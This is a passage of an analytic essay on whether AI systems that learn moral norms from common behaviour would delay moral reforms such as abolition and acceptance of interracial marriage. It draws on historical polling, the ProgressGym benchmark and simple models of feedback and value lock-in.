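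The freezing claim applies mainly to items on such a list that hardly anyone disputes. People already argue about abortion and prisons, so a learner's data would include plenty of dissent whichever side is right. Williams gives a deliberately strange example of an undisputed wrong, in which one half of every human brain contains a second mind that the dominant one gives orders to. If that were true, America would have some 300 million unnoticed slaves, and a frequency learner would have almost no data suggesting that anything was wrong. Its developers could not correct the error by hand either, because they would not know about it. Williams recommends treating research into possible moral mistakes as urgent and keeping society flexible enough to change course quickly once it finds one. A learner that made common norms harder to change would reduce that flexibility.

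### British abolition and the part minorities played

According to *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023), most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all considered it unalterable. When the Quaker Benjamin Lay staged guerrilla theatre to shame slaveholders in his own church, people mocked him. Long afterwards, in the late 1780s, a small group of activists in London began to campaign against the trade. Within a few years, local societies were petitioning Parliament and people of different classes and religions were boycotting slave-grown sugar. The campaign stalled during the conservative reaction to the French Revolution, then revived, and Parliament abolished the trade in 1807.

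Few people acted against slavery at first, but many more disapproved of it, and the campaigners' achievement was to get them to act. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that dislike of slavery was widespread before anyone organised against it. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, which would have made little sense if neither side had thought it blameworthy. Brown compares this to eating meat today, which he thinks most people know to be cruel and do anyway. A learner trained on what Britons said in 1780 might therefore have condemned the slave trade, while one trained on what they bought would have permitted buying sugar grown by slaves.

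"Minority" also fits the free campaigners better than it fits the enslaved. Brown said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that enslaved people did whatever they could to escape slavery and that their revolts were a form of antislavery. In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, enslaved people far outnumbered free people, and the revolution they began in 1791 overthrew the wealthiest slave colony in the Americas. It would be more accurate to say that corrections have often begun with people who lacked power, whether or not they were a minority.

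Historians disagree about how much difference the campaigners made. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and because free-market ideas spread after American independence. Research in the 1970s, notably Seymour Drescher's *Econocide*, showed that the slave economy was still lucrative well into the nineteenth century. Even so, Wyman-McCarthy explains, historians have continued to debate whether broad social changes would have ended slavery without the campaigners.

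Brown and the philosopher William MacAskill both think they had not. Brown emphasises the timing. The American Revolution divided Britain's political elite and broke what he calls a conspiracy of silence about slavery, and the movement arose while the slave trade was at its height. MacAskill, who draws on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), emphasises the choices activists made. Brown believes that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or power. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that they were not inevitable. He accepts that nobody can prove what would have happened without the movement.

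In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement, because new knowledge, technology, larger societies and social movements all promote it and institutions preserve the gains. He does not think progress is guaranteed, but on his account a society that missed one chance to abolish slavery would probably have had others.

The answer to this dispute largely determines whether a frequency learner would have delayed abolition or prevented it. Suppose that campaigners had 20 years after the American Revolution to start a successful movement, with a 10% chance each year. They would have had an 88% chance of starting one in that time. Halving the yearly chance to 5% would have reduced that to 64%. If Brown is right about how long slavery could have lasted, failure might have kept several more generations enslaved. If Sauer is right, failure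 would more probably have delayed abolition until the next opportunity.

Minorities have also begun changes for the worse, such as compulsory sterilisation, which started as the cause of a few educated reformers. A learner that weakened all minorities equally would have hindered those reformers as well as the abolitionists. Its overall effect on moral progress would therefore depend on how common each kind of campaign was and how much good or harm each would have done.

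### Advice, refusal and enforcement

The claim that the system weakens minorities has less direct evidence than any other part of the argument. Kenward and Sinclair acknowledge that few machines were making moral decisions when they wrote in 2021, and they do not estimate how serious the risk is. Most of their support comes from research on other subjects, such as autopilots, rabbis, employment law and green consumers. How far that research applies probably depends on whether the system gives advice, refuses to help or enforces its verdicts.

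A London grocer in 1791 might ask a frequency learner whether to stop selling slave-grown sugar. Nearly every grocer sells it, so the learner replies that selling it is acceptable. The grocer can ignore this answer, or change his mind after reading a pamphlet that afternoon. If he would otherwise have asked another grocer, he would have heard the same answer. The learner weakens the abolitionists only if it replaces a conversation with one of them, or if he trusts it more than he would have trusted the other grocer.

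Kenward and Sinclair, arguing against machines with progressive values, predict that people will resent moral advice from a machine and discount it. The same resentment would limit the influence of a machine that defended common practice, though probably by less, since people are happier to hear that they can carry on as they are.

Advice could also discourage some people more than others from joining a movement. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important person in the English campaign, was still in his twenties when it began and hoped to make his name by it. Brown thinks that leading a movement takes a certain grandiosity. A person with that trait is unlikely to give up when told that most people disagree. The shopkeepers and churchgoers who signed the petitions might have been easier to discourage.

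A system that refuses to help campaigners affects them whether or not anyone accepts its moral judgments. Abolitionists relied on printed material, including a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, which Clarkson said made an "instantaneous impression of horror" on those who saw it. Suppose they had needed a machine to draw and print the diagram, and it had declined requests that most people found improper. If many different machines had been available, another would probably have produced it, but perhaps none would have if a single company had supplied them all or every company had trained its machines on the same norms.

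Enforcement does not require anyone's agreement or trust. If an automated system had let Montgomery's buses move only when every passenger was sitting where the rule required, Rosa Parks could have stopped the bus by staying in her seat, but the other passengers might have turned on her long before the police arrived. If the system had instead refused to let her board after an earlier offence, the boycott's organisers would have had no arrest on the bus to respond to. They could still have called a boycott over something else, but the system would have removed one of the main ways people show they reject a rule.

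The history of the Quakers illustrates the same danger. Brown thinks opposition to slavery could grow among them partly because they had no fixed doctrine and tolerated dissenters more than other churches did. Quakers had owned slaves since they first arrived in America, but purists could argue that slaveholding was un-Quaker, and they eventually won. A system that enforced whatever most Quakers did in 1700 would have left no room for that dissent.

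Some systems already contribute to decisions that governments enforce. Kenward and Sinclair mention algorithms that predict whether criminals will reoffend, whose predictions can affect the length of a sentence, and others that Canada has used to manage migration. Critics have suggested that the Canadian systems reinforce existing ideas about which migrants are more valuable. This comes closer to the freezing claim than the research on autopilots does, because a migrant cannot ignore the result. But the critics' suggestion does not show that attitudes to migrants would have changed faster without the algorithms. A model like Delphi, which only answers questions, has much less power over the people it judges.

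### Improvement or mere difference

Calling abolition a correction assumes that it was an improvement. A relativist, who thinks that moral claims are true only relative to a society or point of view, can accept all of this history and deny that anything was corrected. One reply to a blog post that shares its title with Williams's paper, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, says that people a century from now may see catastrophes in the society of 2025, but that there is "no one true reference frame". On this view, a learner that kept today's norms in place forever would prevent people from coming to hold different ones, but it would do nothing wrong by today's norms.

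Williams addresses his argument to people who believe in objective moral facts and does not try to refute relativism. But relativists also have trouble saying what a past society's view was. In 1860 most people in South Carolina were enslaved, so "South Carolinians thought slavery was acceptable" is plausible only if the enslaved do not count as South Carolinians. A relativist who counts them needs a way to choose between the two groups' standards, and the fact that one group made the laws is not a moral reason to prefer its view.

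In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress*, the philosopher Michael Huemer observes that attitudes to slavery, torture, war, women's suffrage, segregation and many other matters have moved in the same direction for centuries and in almost every country. Random drift would not produce such a consistent trend. Huemer argues that this is because there are objective moral truths and people are slowly discovering them.

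Robin Hanson, the economist who writes the blog, thinks that rising wealth explains the trend better. Rich countries share a group of values that covers many of Huemer's examples, countries come to hold them more strongly as they grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth goes with an unusual jump in those values. Hanson also argues that a steady trend is the wrong pattern for rational learning. Someone who is 60% sure that slavery is wrong, and expects next year's evidence to make her 80% sure, should already be 80% sure. For a rational learner:

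expected belief tomorrow = belief today

A rational learner's beliefs will still change as evidence arrives, but not in a direction she could have predicted. Whole societies are not rational learners, though, especially when powerful people profit from ignoring the evidence. Moral truth could spread through such a society slowly and in one direction as resistance to it weakened.

Even if Hanson is right about the cause, wealth may have changed people's values for the better. His explanation is a stronger objection to the claim that learning from common behaviour freezes values. If growing wealth changes values by itself, campaigners matter less than the argument assumes, and a machine that weakens their influence matters less too. Hanson's explanation fits abolition less well, since the British campaign began while the slave trade was making people rich.

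Sauer thinks there can be moral progress without objective moral facts. He also rejects the argument that societies are converging on the truth, because he finds strong evidence that they agreed on basic values all along and so had no great disagreement to overcome.

Stuart Armstrong, who has written about how AI might learn human values, points out that people from the past would think we had declined. They would ask why we no longer visit our second cousins every fortnight, why we gossip about celebrities instead of our neighbours, and why we leave it to the courts to defend our honour. Armstrong concludes that some changes clearly benefited people who had been treated badly, while other values simply drifted. If so, a learner that froze attitudes to slavery would have stopped progress, but one that froze attitudes to second cousins would not obviously have done so.

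To show that ending slavery was one of the clear benefits, Armstrong imagines a person who would be better off free, with no loss to society. He thinks almost everyone in history would agree that this person should be free, and that defences of slavery therefore rested on claims that some people were better off enslaved or that others gained enough to justify it. His argument depends heavily on the condition that society loses nothing. Some Southern politicians arguing for secession told white people who owned no slaves that emancipation would take away their rank above Black people. Someone who valued that rank for its own sake could accept Armstrong's principle and still defend slavery, because freeing anyone would have threatened that rank.

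In *Progress and Regression* (2025), Rahel Jaeggi tries to avoid relying on a list of good outcomes. She treats progress as a process in which a society learns from experience how to solve its problems, and regression as whatever blocks that learning. Her account fits the freezing claim well, because a machine that stopped people from learning would cause regression whichever norms it preserved. But learning can serve terrible ends. The Nazi officials at the Wannsee Conference of 1942 drew on experience to plan the murder of Europe's Jews, and they regarded that as solving a problem, so something besides the learning process has to explain why this was not progress.

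Kenward and Sinclair use a more limited standard, which they call the Minimal Principle of Moral Progress. A change in values counts as progress if it changes people's behaviour in a way that makes catastrophic, large-scale suffering substantially less likely, without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. They offer this as a sufficient condition, so a change that fails to meet it may still be progress. The principle lets them avoid saying which complete set of values is correct. If they could identify that set, engineers could program it into machines and the worry about calcification would largely disappear.

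The abolition of slavery easily meets the condition. The end of bans on interracial marriage might not, because the bans, though unjust, did not cause suffering on the scale the principle describes. The principle is also not neutral. A slaveholder could have called emancipation a violation of his property rights, and Kenward and Sinclair admit that people disagree about human rights. But a critic who calls abolition merely a change now has to deny that preventing catastrophic suffering is an improvement, which is much harder than denying that modern values are correct.

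Kenward and Sinclair apply the principle to climate change. Most Europeans say they care a great deal about the environment, but their conduct falls far short of this. A machine that learned norms by counting journeys and purchases would accept behaviour that is wrong by its users' stated values. Kenward and Sinclair cite a 2018 estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that even a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon emissions by about half within roughly a decade. On that timescale, a machine that delayed a change in norms by 20 years could do much of the harm of one that prevented it.

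## The reply that norms change in the data

When people change their minds or their conduct, they produce new data, and a system retrained on that data gives new verdicts. A learner that permitted the slave trade in 1780 would have forbidden it once enough Britons opposed it. On this view, a frequency learner may adopt a new norm late, but it cannot entrench the old one.

Developers already release new versions of chat models several times a year, so the retraining this reply depends on is routine. The delay before a new norm affects the model is harder to dismiss, and its length depends on how much weight old data keep. If the model learns norms from what people do, the change may never appear in its data.

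### The average age of the data

Suppose approval of a practice rises in a straight line from zero, by b percentage points a year. After t years:

current approval = b × t

average of all the data so far = b × t / 2

If b is one percentage point a year and the threshold is 50%, current approval reaches the threshold after 50 years and the average reaches it after 100. On a straight line, the average takes twice as long however steep the line is.

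A designer can shorten the delay by giving new data more weight. The usual method is exponential smoothing, which updates an estimate once per period:

new estimate = a × latest data + (1 − a) × old estimate

The latest data have weight a, data from one period earlier have weight a(1 − a), data from two periods earlier have weight a(1 − a)², and so on. The weighted average age of the data is then (1 − a)/a periods. Once a straight-line trend has been running for a while, the estimate lags behind it by this average age. With yearly updates, the lag is one year if a is 0.5 and nine years if a is 0.1. The all-time average also lags by the average age of its data. After t years that age is t/2 years, so the lag keeps growing, while the lag from smoothing stays fixed.

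Developers of language models rarely choose a value for the smoothing parameter a. They pool text from many years, and recent text outweighs old text because people write more each year. If the amount of text grows by 10% a year, the average age of the text in the pool is ten years, the same as smoothing with a = 1/11 gives.

The real lag on a moral question could be longer, because people stop arguing about a practice once nearly everyone accepts it. Few people today have reason to write that a Black woman may marry a white man. Much of the text that directly discusses whether interracial marriage is acceptable comes from the decades when people disagreed about it, and a model learns from that text long after polls show a consensus.

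### Approval of interracial marriage

Americans' views of interracial marriage are a good test of these formulas, because Gallup has asked about them since 1958 and few opinions have changed so much. *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (Carroll, 2007) lists the share who approved of marriages between Black and white people in each poll up to 2007. Approval reached 94% in 2021 (Gallup, *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*, 2021).

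| Year | Approve | Year | Approve | Year | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | 1991 | 48% | 2004 | 76% |
| 1968 | 20% | 1994 | 48% | 2007 | 77% |
| 1972 | 29% | 1997 | 64% | 2011 | 86% |
| 1978 | 36% | 2002 | 65% | 2013 | 87% |
| 1983 | 43% | 2003 | 73% | 2021 | 94% |

The wording changed from "white and colored people" in the 1958 poll to "whites and non-whites" in the polls from 1968 to 1978.

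If approval of interracial marriage moved in a straight line between polls, it passed 50% in early 1995. The average approval since the 1958 poll was 45% in mid-2013 and passed 50% at the start of 2020. A learner that gave all its data equal weight would therefore have kept forbidding interracial marriage for 25 years after most Americans had accepted it. If approval had risen at a constant rate throughout, the delay would have been 36 years and the average would have reached 50% in 2031, but approval rose faster after 1995 than before.

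The results for a learner of this kind depend heavily on when its data begin. Suppose they begin in 1900, and approval was 4% until 1958 and stays at 94% after 2021. Average approval would then reach 50% in about 2081.

Smoothing does much better. With yearly updates and a set to 0.1, the estimate passes 50% in 1999. The lag is shorter than the nine years the formula gives because approval jumped by 16 points between the 1994 and 1997 polls, which pulled the estimate up. But a smoothed estimate is furthest behind when a norm is changing fastest, and in 1997, after the jump, this one was about 17 points too low.

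| What the learner uses | When it first reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| Current approval | Early 1995 |
| Smoothed approval, half the weight on the latest year | 1995 |
| Smoothed approval, a tenth of the weight on the latest year | 1999 |
| Average approval since 1958 | Start of 2020 |
| Average approval since 1900, on the assumptions above | About 2081 |
| Current approval among Black Americans | By 1968 |
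| Current approval among Americans aged 50 and over | About 2004 |

The last two rows show that the choice of reference class can matter as much as the weight on old data. In 1968, the first year for which Gallup could report Black opinion separately, 56% of Black Americans approved. A majority of white Americans first approved in the 1997 poll. A learner trained on Black opinion would have been almost 30 years ahead of one trained by the same method on white opinion.

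The date when approval of interracial marriage passed one half also depends on how people without an opinion are counted. In 1991, 48% approved, 42% disapproved and 10% had no opinion. Approval was therefore 53% among people who took a side, and on that measure it passed one half in about 1987 instead of 1995. In 1987, 52% of Mississippi's voters chose to remove a ban on interracial marriage that the state could no longer enforce. But 44 of the 82 counties voted to keep it, so a learner that gave each county one vote would have kept the ban.

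The delay also depends on which question people are asked. Pew Research Center's *Intermarriage in the U.S. 50 Years After Loving v. Virginia* (2017) reports that the share of non-Black adults who said they would oppose a close relative marrying a Black person fell from 63% in 1990 to 14% in 2017. But in 2017 only 39% of adults said that the growing number of people marrying someone of a different race was good for society, so a learner trained on answers to that question would still have been below its threshold.

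### Counting marriages instead of opinions

A learner that judged marriage between people of different races or ethnicities by how common it is might never approve of it, though nearly everyone now accepts it. In 1967, 3% of newlyweds had married someone of a different race or ethnicity. By 2019, the share was 19% among newlyweds and 11% among all married adults, according to Pew Research Center's *In Vice President Kamala Harris, we can see how America has changed*. At that rate of increase, the share among newlyweds would reach one half in about 2120.

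Even these figures make the learner's evidence look stronger than it is, because they include marriages between Hispanic and non-Hispanic people, which made up 54% of intermarried couples in 2015. Gallup asks only about marriages between Black and white people, which were less than 1% of all marriages in 2010, according to Gallup's *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958* (2013). The figure is higher in a broader count that includes partners as well as spouses. Axios' *Survey* (2026) describes a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Brookings Institution in which about a quarter of adults had a spouse or partner of a different race or ethnicity. Even among people under 30, it was only about a third.

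Some of the shortfall reflects lasting separation. Axios notes that Americans' social networks remain more segregated than the make-up of the population would predict. But much of it is arithmetic. Take a town that is 85% white and 15% Black, where everyone marries without any regard to race. The share of mixed couples would be:

2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5%

With a threshold of one half, the learner would forbid interracial marriage even in a town with no racial prejudice. If such a town has only two groups, mixed couples can make up half of all couples only if the groups are equal in size. With more groups the share could be higher, but what the learner forbids would still depend on the make-up of the population, which has nothing to do with whether the marriages are acceptable.

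Retraining cannot fix this, because interracial marriages are a minority in the data. The learner would treat them as it treated beekeeping in the slave-holding town, which it forbade only because few people kept bees. A designer could count something else, such as how often relatives attend a mixed couple's wedding. But the designer would already have to know that a rare practice can be accepted to see that attendance was the right thing to count.

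### People who judge by what is common

The reply depends on people changing their norms so that the learner can follow. That might seem doubtful, because people also learn norms partly from how common a behaviour is. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments testing whether people judge an act more favourably when they see more of it.

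Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) describes an experiment in which participants watched others play a public goods game. Each player receives money and either keeps it or invests some of it for the benefit of the whole group. After each round, participants judged whether the players' choices were right and whether the players should lose money for them. They thought generosity was better than selfishness overall, but they judged both to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when most players behaved that way. They also reached their judgements faster when the behaviour was common. How common selfishness was also changed their willingness to pay to punish it.

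Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, examined the same tendency in six studies with 2,671 people. Telling participants how common or uncommon various behaviours were changed both their beliefs about what others approve of and their own moral judgements. A designer who polls people's opinions instead of counting what they do therefore still gets results influenced by common behaviour, because people partly base their opinions on it.

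*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports an experiment with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Participants punished betrayal more when most of their partners cooperated. But they did not punish cooperators just as heavily when most partners betrayed them, as they would have if they had simply been enforcing conformity. People's judgements thus depend only partly on how common an act is, so someone could still condemn a common practice.

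Lindstrom and colleagues then simulated populations whose members judge behaviour by how common it is. Norms still changed, as they had in Kohne and colleagues' simulated networks, but here they were stable for long periods and sometimes changed suddenly.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how a population of this kind can move so abruptly. In his example, adapted here to Montgomery, each of 100 bus passengers will sign a petition against the seating rule once enough others have signed. One will sign alone, one needs a single earlier signature, one needs two, and so on up to a passenger who needs 99. The first signs, which persuades the second, and eventually all 100 sign. If the passenger who needed one earlier signature needs two instead, the first passenger signs and nobody follows. The two groups are almost identical, but a learner would find 100% opposition to the rule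 in one and 1% in the other, and could not have predicted which outcome to expect from the previous day's counts.

Alger (2025), in *Norms and norm change*, derives thresholds like these from a mix of self-interest, moral concern and attitudes to sacrificing more or less than others. In that model, people who care about doing right may still wait to cooperate until enough others do.

Damon Centola and colleagues ran an experiment in 2018 to look for a tipping point. They put people into ten online groups and paid them for agreeing with a partner on a name for a person in a photograph. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. When the confederates made up about a quarter or more of the group, most of the others switched to the new name. Smaller minorities failed to change the group's choice, and in one case the difference between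 failure and success was a single person.

The name was a pure convention, and nobody lost anything by switching. Slaveholders would have lost a fortune by giving up slavery, so there is no reason to expect a quarter of the population to be enough to end it. The experiment does show that change can begin with people who don't copy the majority. The confederates kept using their name when almost nobody else did, which a frequency learner would not do.

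People also respond to the direction of a trend. In 2017 Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton had some customers in a café queue read that 30% of Americans try to limit how much meat they eat, and others read that 30% had started trying in the previous five years. Of those who read about the change, 34% ordered a meal without meat, compared with 17% of those who read only the current level. Some later studies of meat-eating found little or no effect, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a learner that applies a threshold treats both cases the same and discards the information that a practice is gaining or losing support.

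### ProgressGym

A learner could use that information to forecast where a norm is heading. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the main attempt to test this with *ProgressGym*, a set of historical data, models and tests. They wanted AI systems to learn how human values change, so that the systems would not entrench the values of their own time.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and divided it by century. For each century they trained one model with 8 billion parameters and another with 70 billion, to stand in for the people of that century. They then asked a model 5,104 questions about matters such as lying, loyalty and the origin of the universe, and summarised its answers as 19 numbers. They measured the similarity of two models' values as the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

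An AI system moves through the centuries one at a time. At each step, the century's model chooses between pairs of answers, and the system trains on its choices. There are three tasks:

- **Following.** The system should match the values of the current century. A perfect score is 8.
- **Predicting.** The system should match the values of later centuries while seeing only the past and present. A perfect score is 45.
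- **Co-evolving.** The system's answers also influence the model that stands in for people. The researchers train that model on the next century's answers and then on the system's, and compare the result with what happened historically. A perfect score is again 45.

The last two tasks reward closeness to the future. The scoring rule finds the best match from each century onwards, then adds these together. With three centuries, a system whose similarities to them are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, from earliest to latest, scores 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6, or 2.3. If the order is reversed, the best match from every starting point is 0.9 and the score is 2.7.

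Qiu and colleagues call this a measure of progress, but it measures change, and they say they deliberately made no assumption about which direction is better. If people's values became worse in the next century, a system that anticipated the decline would score higher than one that resisted it.

The simplest method they tested just trains on each century's choices as they arrive. The alternative, which they call extrapolation, trains on a forecast. Each choice counts as +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, and the method extends the sequence of past choices with a line or curve. By the theorem in the paper's appendix, a first-order forecast for one century ahead is:

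2 × this century − last century

A second-order forecast for two centuries ahead is:

6 × this century − 8 × last century + 3 × the century before

Suppose the eighteenth century's model accepts slavery (−1) and the models for the next two centuries reject it (+1 each). From the twentieth century, the first-order forecast is 2 − 1 = 1, a continued rejection. The second-order forecast is 6 − 8 − 3 = −5, a strong acceptance of slavery in the twenty-second century, because the curve fitted to these values falls after they level off. The software repeats a training example up to five times when the forecast preference is strong, so it would train the system on five copies of an example that accepts slavery.

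The paper's main text gives a different formula, one order lower. Under that formula, the first-order method is the same as following, and the second-order method draws a straight line, which would avoid the return to slavery.

In the results, following often did as well as forecasting or better. Taking the best score that each method achieved in any version:

| Method | Following (out of 8) | Predicting (out of 45) | Co-evolving (out of 45) |
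|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 7.03 | 31.68 | 38.65 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.75 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Following scored highest even on the prediction task. Second-order extrapolation scored highest on the co-evolving task, but by less than 1%. The choice of training procedure made a much bigger difference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual procedure for chat models, relies on fitted scores, while direct preference optimisation trains on the choices themselves. Prediction scores ranged from 5 to 29 with reinforcement learning, partly because repeated training sometimes left the system unable to answer questions properly. They were all between 29 and 32 with direct preference optimisation.

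Qiu and colleagues describe the results as "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". They ran the tests only on the smaller models and did not compare either method with a system that never updated. That comparison would be valuable because the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers to some moral questions, and a system that never updated might have scored well on those.

The similarity could mean that basic morality has hardly changed since the thirteenth century, or that the models fail to represent the past. There are good reasons to suspect the models. All of them are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, so the thirteenth-century model was trained on text about abolition before it was trained on the thirteenth-century documents. The researchers also used another modern model to clean the historical documents and put old or foreign language into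 modern English. When they asked the thirteenth-century model about God and the King, its answer was that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God." A modern textbook describes medieval beliefs this way, but a medieval subject would have been more likely to say that his own king was appointed by God.

The mix of sources also changes over time. About 69% of the text comes from a legal collection that starts in 1710, so some of the apparent change in values between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries could be a change from books to legal documents. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also say that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

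The Gallup polls allow a simpler test of forecasting. Suppose a learner assumes that approval of interracial marriage will change as much in the next ten years as it did in the past ten. It would have rightly approved of interracial marriage in 1976, about 19 years before most Americans did. It was early because it overestimated how fast people would change. It expected approval to reach 50% in 1986, when the true figure was about 45%. In 2013 the same rule would have predicted approval of 103% by 2023.

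### Leaving the change to other people

A learner that follows opinion supports a reform only once most people already agree with it, which is when the reform needs support least. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loving v. Virginia* that states could not ban interracial marriage. A year later, Gallup found that 20% of Americans approved of such marriages. If the judges had deferred to a learner that reported the majority's view without any lag, they would not have struck down the bans until 1995. Some people who disapproved of the marriages may still have opposed the bans, so the learner's answer about the bans might have changed somewhat sooner, but almost certainly not by 1967 in the states that still had them.

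The ruling also helped create the data that a learner would later follow. Pew Research Center attributes the initial rise in intermarriage to legal changes. A learner could catch up in the 1990s because judges, campaigners and couples had acted against common opinion decades earlier. If they had all followed a learner instead, the learner would have had much less change to learn from.

Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* compared the same generations in 1991 and 2011 and found that approval had risen by 30 points or more in each. It concluded that adults changing their minds probably contributed more to the rise than younger generations replacing older ones. Millions of people were therefore open to persuasion during the years when they would have heard from a slow learner that interracial marriage was unacceptable. Advice to adults would have had little to do with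 the change if generational replacement had been its only cause.

Even so, such a learner might have been late without holding them back. But a defender of following has to assume that the learner has little influence on the opinions it later learns from, since otherwise the data would not change as they would have without it. Qiu and colleagues reject following as a solution for this reason, saying it "still tends to reinforce the status quo".

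Forecasting would help with reforms already under way, but not with those that have yet to begin. In 1958 there was no earlier poll to extend a trend from. Qiu and colleagues also point out that new moral concepts seem to have been a major cause of past progress, and that extending existing trends will not produce a concept nobody has thought of. They suggest that AI systems might help by doing moral philosophy, which would mean relying on reasons instead of frequencies.

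### Trends that run the wrong way

After Reconstruction, the period of federal intervention in the South that ended in 1877, white Southerners gradually wrote segregation into law. By 1900, all 11 former Confederate states had passed laws separating railway passengers by race. Tennessee was first, in 1881, followed by Florida in 1887, Mississippi in 1888, Texas in 1889, Louisiana in 1890, and Alabama, Arkansas and Georgia in 1891. The Carolinas and Virginia were last.

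A learner that counted these states' current laws would have switched from the better answer to the worse one in 1891, when the number with a railway segregation law rose from five to eight out of 11. It would have made this change by following the data perfectly. A learner that forecast norms could have recommended segregation as the coming norm by 1889, because the number had risen from two in 1887 to four in 1889, and extending that rise gives six by 1891.

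A slow learner has an advantage here. If it averaged all the years since 1877, it would not have endorsed railway segregation until about 1905, a delay of 14 years. The same long memory would have delayed its acceptance of interracial marriage by 25 years. No value of *a* speeds up good changes and slows down bad ones, because the formula treats both alike.

The people who objected most were also disappearing from election results, an important source of data. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896. In 1898 the state adopted a new constitution that kept most of them from registering, and by 1904 only about 1,300 were registered. A learner that retrained on election results would have recorded a sharp fall in support for Black citizens' rights, much of it because most Black citizens could no longer vote.

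Even a long, steady trend can stop. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose for more than two decades, but Fortune (2026) reports that it fell from 71% in 2022 and 2023 to 65% in May 2026, mostly because of a decline among Republicans. With a threshold of one half, a learner that followed national opinion would still permit same-sex marriage, but one that followed Republicans, 37% of whom support it, would forbid it. A forecaster that extended the fall from 2023 in a straight line would forbid it from about the end of 2033. Three years of polls are weak evidence of a lasting decline, but a straight-line forecast doesn't account for that uncertainty.

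A better forecast would need some account of why opinions change. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes one based on the kinds of argument people give for each side. It aims to explain why opinion in many countries moved quickly in favour of gay and lesbian rights but hardly moved on abortion. Pontus Strimling and colleagues found that a position tends to gain support when people defend it mainly by appealing to harm and fairness, and that appeals to authority, loyalty or purity are less persuasive.

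When approval of interracial marriage stood at 4%, such a model could have given a learner grounds to expect it to grow, since the case for allowing these marriages rested on fairness and the case against them often rested on purity. The model might do less well on segregation in the 1890s, because defenders of segregation also used the language of fairness, promising accommodation that was "equal but separate". A learner that classified arguments by their wording could have mistaken this for a genuine appeal to fairness.

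## How a learner's verdicts change the behaviour it learns from

When people act on a learner's verdicts, their actions become data for its next version, which creates a feedback loop. The learner permits a practice because it is common, and the practice stays common partly because the learner permits it. The reply that norms change in the data leaves out this influence. ProgressGym's co-evolving task simulated such a loop, with models in place of people. The harm from a real loop would depend on how many choices the learner changes and how long those changes last.

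### Steering towards the majority

A small model shows how the same loop can slow a reform or stop it. Its numbers are an illustration, not estimates for any real system. Let x be the share of London households that refuse to buy slave-grown sugar, and suppose that campaigners would raise it by d = 0.02, or two percentage points, every year. A system steers a fraction s of all households towards whatever the majority does. While x is below one half, most households buy the sugar, so the system turns some refusers back into buyers:

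next year's share = (1 − s)(x + d)

The share stops moving when next year's equals this year's, which happens at:

x = (1 − s)d / s

If s is 0.05, that is 0.95 × 0.02 / 0.05, or 38%. At that level the refusers gain two points a year from campaigning and lose two to the system, so they never become the majority. If s is 0.03, the formula gives 65%. The refusers then do pass one half, but in year 49 instead of year 25. The dividing line is the value of s at which the share settles at exactly one half:

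critical s = d / (0.5 + d) = 0.02 / 0.52 = 0.038

| Fraction of households steered | Level the refusers approach while in the minority | When they reach one half, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | Year 25 |
| 0.02 | 98% | Year 36 |
| 0.03 | 65% | Year 49 |
| 0.038 | 51% | Year 114 |
| 0.05 | 38% | Never |

A slower reform is easier to stop. If campaigning added only one point a year, steering 2% of households would be enough.

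Once more than half of households refuse the sugar, the system starts steering buyers towards refusing. With s at 0.03, the share of refusers then rises from one half to 100% in 19 years, compared with 25 years through campaigning alone. When the system is introduced can therefore matter as much as its strength. With s at 0.05, a system introduced when 45% of households refused would push that share back towards 38%, while the same system introduced at 51% would help raise it to 100%.

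The model assumes that campaigners gain the same two points however few supporters they have. If refusers instead recruit their neighbours, and their number would otherwise grow by 4% a year, steering 5% of them back to buying each year makes the group shrink by about 1% a year until it disappears. The model also assumes that households steered back to buying keep buying until campaigners win them over again. If they went back to refusing of their own accord the next year, a system with s at 0.05 would delay the majority by little more than a year.

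### From delay to lock-in

A stable halt need not be permanent. If campaigners raised their yearly gain from 2 points to 2.7, the refusers would pass one half even with the system steering 5% of households. Switching the system off for seven years would also be enough, and the system would then help the refusers once it was switched back on. Value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to change, requires something that stops people from taking such steps. A government that controlled the system and banned campaigning might stop them.

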